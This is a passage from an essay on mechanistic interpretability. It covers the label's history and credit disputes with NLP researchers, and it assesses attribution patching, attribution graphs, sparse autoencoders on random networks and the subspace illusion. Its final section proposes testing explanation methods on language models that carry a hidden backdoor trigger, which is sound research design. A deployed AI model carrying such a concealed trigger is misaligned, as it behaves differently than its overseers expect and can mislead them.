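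However, people probably did not spend years reinventing the method. Belinkov co-authored both Vig's paper and the ROME paper, so at least one person carried the idea from the first to the second. Nanda learned the technique from the later paper and credited the wrong source. The 2020 work deserved the credit for the basic experiment, which mechanistic researchers then extended with path patching. Nanda traces path patching to one of the first circuit studies of a language model. It sends the new activation only to a chosen later component, so researchers can test whether one attention head affects the output through another.

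Saphra and Wiegreffe agree, however, that the research on induction heads went beyond earlier work. In 2019 Olga Kovaleva and colleagues had described individual attention heads in BERT that behaved in predictable ways. The mechanistic researchers explained how two such heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that this discovery excited NLP researchers, who would hardly have reacted that way to something they already knew.

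Steering lies somewhere in between. In the 2010s, NLP researchers found that they could do arithmetic with word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of this idea in steering vectors. An NLP paper extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022, a year before a well-known paper from the AI safety community. Applying the arithmetic to the inner state of a whole model is an advance on applying it to single words, but NLP researchers had done that too.

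The newcomers ignored an older literature whose warnings may have been more useful to them than its methods. By 2019 NLP researchers had found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and simpler probes. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough mapping can match an algorithm to a network with random weights. Their result was new because it concerned interventions and not just reading information from activations, but anyone who knew the dispute about probes had good reason to expect a similar problem.

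Overall, the complaint about credit was justified, but it was wrong to suggest that the mechanistic researchers had found nothing new. Ravfogel's post was more careful. He exempted the sparse autoencoder from his claim that the results were old, though he suspected that many of the findings did not need it. In later comparisons, simple probes did as well as sparse autoencoders or better, so his suspicion looks reasonable, at least for classification.

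### What the label can tell a reader

There is a decent case for defining the term by who does the work, because this fits how many people actually speak and can help a reader guess what a paper will contain. Someone from the mechanistic community is more likely to look for circuits, study how abilities form during training, or follow up a recent result from Anthropic. Someone from the NLP tradition is more likely to use linguistics or automata theory, which studies what simple abstract machines can compute. The two groups also tend to read different papers, so a reader who recognises the community behind a paper will know where to look for relevant work that it may omit.

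However, these are only tendencies, and each group has members who work on the other's favourite topics. The definition also gives strange results when researchers apply it strictly. Geiger's work on causal abstraction meets the causal definition about as well as any research does, but his 2020 BlackboxNLP paper would not count as mechanistic in the narrow community sense because it belongs to the NLP tradition. A simple probing experiment by a recent MATS participant would count.

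The evidence is also partly circular, because Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by their lead authors, so "mechanistic" marks a social network by definition in their scheme. Nanda's glossary and Andreas's remark suggest that some other people used the word that way too, but testing this properly would require checking which papers other researchers call mechanistic and whether a paper's method or its authors' background better predicts the label.

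### Why NLP researchers took up the label

Saphra and Wiegreffe ask, only half joking, "Who wouldn't want to work on mechanistic interpretability?" For professors, one reason to use the term was to attract students. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people who were about to start a PhD what excited them most, the overwhelming answer was mechanistic interpretability.

Money was another reason for NLP researchers to adopt the term. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Student societies at elite universities discussed the subject over free meals. Using the term also let NLP researchers show that they were part of a conversation that had become much larger than their own. As more of them used it, the term stopped separating the two groups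 and came to cover interpretability in general.

These incentives were real, but Saphra and Wiegreffe do not show how much they mattered. None of the people they quote reports changing a label to attract students or funding. A more innocent explanation is that once "mechanistic" covered any study of a model's internals, it correctly described what many NLP researchers had been doing since 2016. Under either explanation, people would relabel their work without changing it, so the relabelling alone cannot show which is right.

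The newcomers were open to others using the name. In a 2024 post, Nanda noted that people who did not seem to identify with effective altruism now used the term for their own work, and said he was happy that the field was growing outside the "EA bubble".

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular, and say that its work on circuits has inspired NLP researchers too. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, describes a field that grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. But Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that the field's support may not last. Many mechanistic researchers also belong to the AI safety community, where some people doubt that the work reduces risk. If that community loses interest, the field could lose some of its people and money.

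### The two groups in 2025 and 2026

The clearest sign that the groups have come together is a competition at the NLP researchers' own workshop, BlackboxNLP. The call for submissions, *Shared Task* (2025), described mechanistic interpretability as a rapidly advancing field and invited teams to locate circuits and causal variables in language models. Belinkov, who had complained about neglected work two years earlier, was one of the organisers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported the results and presented the competition as a way to measure progress in mechanistic interpretability.

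Some researchers now work in both groups. Aaron Mueller and Geiger led the creation of the benchmark that the competition used. Mueller helped to edit that year's BlackboxNLP papers, and Geiger had helped to organise the 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML. Both groups also contributed to the review by Sharkey and colleagues. Its contributors included Geiger and the academics David Bau and Mor Geva, as well as researchers from AI companies and safety groups.

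The meetings are still separate. In a talk in November 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that members of the mechanistic community rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, although Belinkov had publicly asked them to submit papers and BlackboxNLP had invited some to a panel in 2023. At that panel, Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers were engaging with general machine-learning conferences but not with specialised NLP venues.

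Both workshops have continued since then. The mechanistic workshop at NeurIPS 2025, another large machine-learning conference, drew more than 600 people (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno). BlackboxNLP received 99 submissions that year (BlackboxNLP, 2025). These figures measure different things, but they suggest that each group can attract enough interest to hold its own workshop. None of the seven editors listed in *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) had organised the ICML workshop of 2024. This is weaker evidence of a split than it may seem, because few people choose to organise two workshops.

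The older vocabulary has also survived. The organisers of BlackboxNLP (2026) added a special track on whether others can reproduce interpretability results, and they call the field "NLP interpretability" when they describe the track. The topics in BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) still include simplified and formal languages, which Saphra and Wiegreffe associated with the NLP tradition. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka go further and write that academics have not broadly adopted the term "mechanistic". This is hard to accept as a general statement, because the best-known academic workshop on the subject runs a competition under that name, but they are right that not everyone uses it.

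Researchers also still sort methods by origin. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits probes, attribution and concept-based methods to the wider NLP and representation-learning communities, and says they may complement or replace mechanistic analysis. The survey still treats these methods as somewhat separate from the field, but it gives NLP researchers the credit they asked for in 2023. Nanda also placed probes outside the field in 2022, but by 2025 he was recommending them.

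## Does the separation from saliency maps still hold?

Olah chose the name to set his work apart from saliency maps. That reason still holds only if mechanistic methods work differently from saliency maps or are more reliable, and neither is obvious any more. Mechanistic researchers now use gradients to find the important parts of a model, and several of their tools have given plausible results for networks with random weights, as some saliency methods did in 2018.

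### Gradients as a substitute for patching

Activation patching measures the effect of an internal part exactly, but it requires a separate run of the model for each part. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion places to patch among the neurons of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a shortcut that estimates the effect of every patch from two forward passes and one backward pass. He developed it at Anthropic and gives much of the credit to his team there, which included Olah.

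Let *a* be an activation in the run that the researcher wants to change, and *a′* its value on another prompt. The output *y* could be the difference between the logits of two names. Attribution patching treats *y* as a straight line in *a*:

$$\Delta y \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

Gradient times input gives input *i* the score

$$R_i = x_i\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

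If *a* is the input $x_i$ and *a′* is zero, the first formula becomes the second with its sign reversed, because the first gives the change in the output and the second gives the decrease. Attribution patching uses the same mathematics, but it scores internal parts of the model and compares them with their values on a real prompt instead of with zero. This was not entirely new, since *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had multiplied hidden activations by their derivatives in 2018.

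The shortcut can therefore fail in the same way as gradient times input. In the one-unit network $y = 2\max(0,\; x_1 - 3x_2 - 1)$, *h* is 0 on the input (3, 1) and 2 on (6, 1). Patching the 2 into the run on (3, 1) has an estimated effect of (2 − 0) × 2 = 4, which equals the true effect. If a researcher instead patches the sum just before the ReLU, which is −1 on (3, 1) and 2 on (6, 1), the true effect is still 4, but the estimate is 0 because the ReLU's derivative is 0 at −1. Gradient times input gave both inputs a score of zero at (3, 1) for the same reason.

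A function with a ceiling, such as $f(a) = \min(a, 1)$, causes a similar problem. Moving *a* from 3 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is 0, which predicts no change. Moving *a* from 0 to 3 raises the output by only 1, but the gradient at 0 is 1, which predicts a rise of 3.

Attention in transformers has such a ceiling, because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens according to the difference between their scores. With a difference of 6, the first token gets 99.8 per cent of the attention. If a patch changes the difference to −6, the first token's share falls to 0.2 per cent, but the gradient predicts a fall of only about 3 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important parts of the attention mechanism in this way. Their improved version, AtP\*, recalculates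 the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

AtP\* also deals with effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a part raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the part looks unimportant. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

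They then actually patch the highest-scoring parts, in ranked order, to remove any whose effects the gradient overestimated. To look for parts whose effects it underestimated, they patch random groups of the remaining parts and calculate how likely it is that a large effect remains undetected. Nanda similarly recommends attribution patching as a way to find hypotheses that more rigorous methods can test. He found the estimates decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream.

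Checking the scores by intervention is good practice, but people can also check a saliency map this way. Binder and colleagues did so by covering the regions that scored highest on a map. Patching at least inserts values that the model produces, but it puts them alongside activations from a different prompt, and the combination may never occur naturally.

Researchers can now use gradient scores to find circuits, which Olah had wanted to distinguish from saliency maps. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy use gradients to estimate the importance of every connection between a model's parts, then remove the least important ones. They report that this outperforms all earlier automatic methods for finding circuits. The method identifies a subgraph but doesn't explain what it computes, so researchers still have to work out the algorithm, if there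 is one that people can understand.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, use attribution to trace intermediate steps. The researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what a layer will output instead of rewriting the activations it receives. For one prompt, they then hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features. The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

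$$c_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of *s* and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of the paths between them. If one feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, and another has an activation of 4 and a weight of −1, they contribute 6 and −4. The researchers remove the small contributions and draw the rest as a graph that leads from the tokens of the prompt to the model's answer.

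This is gradient times activation again, but applied only to the step from one feature to the input of the next, where the sum is exact. Olah's group had used single-step attribution in the same way to check its curve detectors. However, the sum is exact only for the substitute, so the graph needs extra terms for the substitute's errors. The graph also does not show why the attention heads attended where they did, and like a saliency map, it describes a single input.

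The researchers check an attribution graph by suppressing or replacing features in the original model. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A saliency map could have shown that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but it could not have shown the role of Texas, because it covers only the input and Texas does not appear in the prompt. The attribution graph therefore adds a claim about an intermediate step, and the replacement experiment could have shown that claim to be wrong.

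### The charge of repeated failure

A commenter on an AI safety forum found it questionable that the term "mechanistic interpretability" was coined to distance Olah's research from methods with fundamental weaknesses, given that mechanistic methods keep failing at exactly the same points. They also complained that people in the field mostly ignored the wider literature on explainable AI, which had discussed these problems for years.

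*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) supports much of this. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis ran many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper lists saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction as methods that can all produce plausible explanations of random networks.

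The paper also argues that these failures share a root cause because, in each case, the evidence does not single out one explanation. This happens in two ways. With saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders, many explanations fit the same observations. With causal methods, a correct experiment can support more than one explanation because the network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. The commenter is therefore right that the old and new methods share a basic weakness, but overlooks this difference in saying "exactly the same points".

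### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the 2018 randomisation test, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions of the same models with random weights. One version was the model before training. In another, they replaced all the weights with random values except those that turn tokens into numbers and back. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

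They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A larger language model read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. Next, it received passages with certain tokens marked and used only the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. A high score means the description fits the feature well.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In small models, the random versions scored worse relative to the trained ones. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were also often similar for trained and random versions.

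One possible reason is that text already has the structure that sparse autoencoders look for. Suppose the numbers that represent a token are a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, where most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is a sum of the same few features in new directions. A sparse autoencoder can then find a feature for a particular word even though the network has learned nothing about that word. The description "active on the word *cat*" would be correct but would reveal nothing about training. The digit that remained visible in saliency maps of random MNIST networks had a similar origin, because the shape came from the image.

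Heap and colleagues did find a difference that did not show up in the usual scores. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests that the features became more abstract. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

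This result is less damaging than the 2018 result for Guided Backprop, which gave the same explanation of an image before and after randomisation. Here the explanations differed, and only their average scores were alike. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that sparse autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models than from randomised ones. They also mention two earlier studies that found a clearer separation, one of single-layer transformers and one of chess-playing models. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be rare in the way that word meanings are. If so, chess would be a better test than ordinary text, much as Yona and Greenfeld's side-by-side photographs were a better test than single digits.

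*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* turned the test around by keeping the language model trained and making the autoencoder partly random. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in activation space. In one version the researchers fixed the encoder at random values, and in another the decoder. In a third, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. They compared these versions with fully trained autoencoders, mainly on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The paper's summary figures are:

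| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most for the causal definition, because that test intervenes on the model and still does not favour the trained autoencoder. Even if a causal test shows that researchers can use a set of features to change a model, it may not show that the model itself uses them.

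However, calling the third version "partly random" understates how much it can learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a learned component three quarters as long as its random one, and the autoencoder has tens of thousands of features. The results are strong evidence that common scores can't be used to validate an autoencoder's features, but they don't prove that a fully trained autoencoder's features are no better than random.

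### A patch that creates its own pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a problem with one kind of causal experiment, in which researchers patch an activation along only one direction. Researchers do this because a feature may correspond to a direction and not to a whole layer.

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged:

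$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first also holds the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Now suppose someone patches from the run on 6 into the run on 2, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch splits this difference equally between the two units, adding 2 to each. The hidden values change from (2, 0, 2) to (4, 2, 2), and the output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6.

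The patch produces this result by taking information from a unit that doesn't affect the network's output and using it to switch on a unit that is normally off. The third unit, which normally determines the output, still holds 2. A successful patch should produce the same result, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Earlier research had found that the MLP layer they studied contributed little to this task. Using distributed alignment search, which learns directions from the results of many swaps, they still found a direction in that layer that seemed to hold the order of the names. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, so a value above 100 per cent means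 that the model on average came to prefer the wrong one.

| What they patched | In the MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the part that cannot affect the relevant later computation. Removing it destroyed most of the effect in the MLP layer but little of the effect in the residual stream. Patching can therefore find a real feature, and researchers can use this removal test to distinguish it from an illusory one. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because every contribution to a token's position has to pass through it.

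The illusion may also explain why other researchers found that ROME, a method that edits a single fact in a language model, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that many ROME edits are nearly equivalent to changes along one direction, and such changes can switch on an unused pathway. An edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome is therefore poor evidence about where the model stored the fact that the tower is in Paris.

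Makelov and colleagues think the direction in the MLP layer probably does not reflect a real mechanism, partly because they could find an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. That is a good reason to distrust the direction, since random weights cannot store a mechanism that the model learned. They accept that they cannot rule out in every case that the layer contains two signals about the order of the names, which normally cancel out and which the patch separates. They also accept that their toy network looks different if one chooses other coordinates for its hidden units. Their experiment with random weights also shows that the randomisation test that Guided Backprop had failed can be applied to a causal method.

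### Testing explanations against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to make this comparison routine. A researcher applies the same method to a trained network and to *B* randomised copies of it, then calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If 7 of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is too weak to count as a finding by the usual standard of 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network.

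The paper tried this on three probing tasks, each time with 100 random copies. Probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Token representations explained about 45 per cent of the variance before any layer had processed them, and still explained about 38 per cent after the last random layer. The trained model did clearly better than that in its final layers, so training had improved the predictions.

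The information can be present even when a test fails. A word's part of speech is often easy to guess from the word alone, and random layers do not erase that information. The test measures how much the trained network adds to what was in the input, and a claim about the network's mechanism usually depends on that.

Some researchers would reply that each failure is specific to one method and that better methods will fix it. The paper answers that many of the fixes so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are statistical controls introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work, which is fair because researchers looking for hypotheses don't need to prove them yet. It also calls protection against random networks a low bar. An explanation can meet that standard and still be wrong about how the trained network works.

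### A difference of kind or of degree

The original contrast with saliency maps holds better for some senses of "mechanistic interpretability" than for others. It is clearest when the term means reverse engineering. The formula for addition modulo 113 describes what the network does with every pair of numbers, and researchers can check it against the weights. A saliency map describes only one input and does not identify the algorithm. Better saliency maps would not remove this difference, because the two explanations contain different kinds of information. But the difference applies only where someone has recovered an algorithm, so far mostly in small networks and parts of larger ones.

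The gap between mechanistic interpretability and saliency maps is narrower under the causal definition. Attribution patching and saliency maps both estimate the effects of changes, and researchers can check either estimate by making the change. But mechanistic interpretability still requires a hypothesis about the steps between input and output, like the Texas features in the Dallas example. The subspace illusion shows that even a hypothesis that predicts the result of a patch may need further tests.

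If "mechanistic" covers any study of a model's internals, mechanistic work differs from saliency maps mainly in examining internal components instead of inputs. A list of the most important attention heads is the same kind of result as a list of the most important pixels, and it can mislead in the same ways. Under the community definition, there is no technical contrast, because a saliency map would count as mechanistic if a researcher from the mechanistic interpretability community published it.

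An experiment could determine whether the best mechanistic explanations differ from saliency maps in kind or only in degree. One team would explain a network using a limited set of inputs. Other people, given only the explanation, would then predict what the network does on a different kind of input.

The one-unit network and its counterpart without a ReLU are a small example. Their saliency maps are the same wherever the unit is active, so someone using any number of maps from that region would predict the same output for both networks at (3, 1). The actual outputs differ there, so the prediction must be wrong for at least one network. Someone who had read the two algorithms from the weights would predict both outputs correctly.

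For large language models, researchers could use pairs of models that behave alike on ordinary prompts but differently on rare ones, for instance because one has a backdoor. The explainers would not know what triggers the rare behaviour. Researchers could use randomised models to measure how much of any success came from the prompts, and a group without explanations to measure how much people can guess. If mechanistic explanations revealed the rare behaviour while attribution scores stayed at chance however many prompts they covered, the two approaches would differ in kind. If the scores caught up as they covered more prompts, or if both approaches improved the guesses only a little, they would differ in degree.
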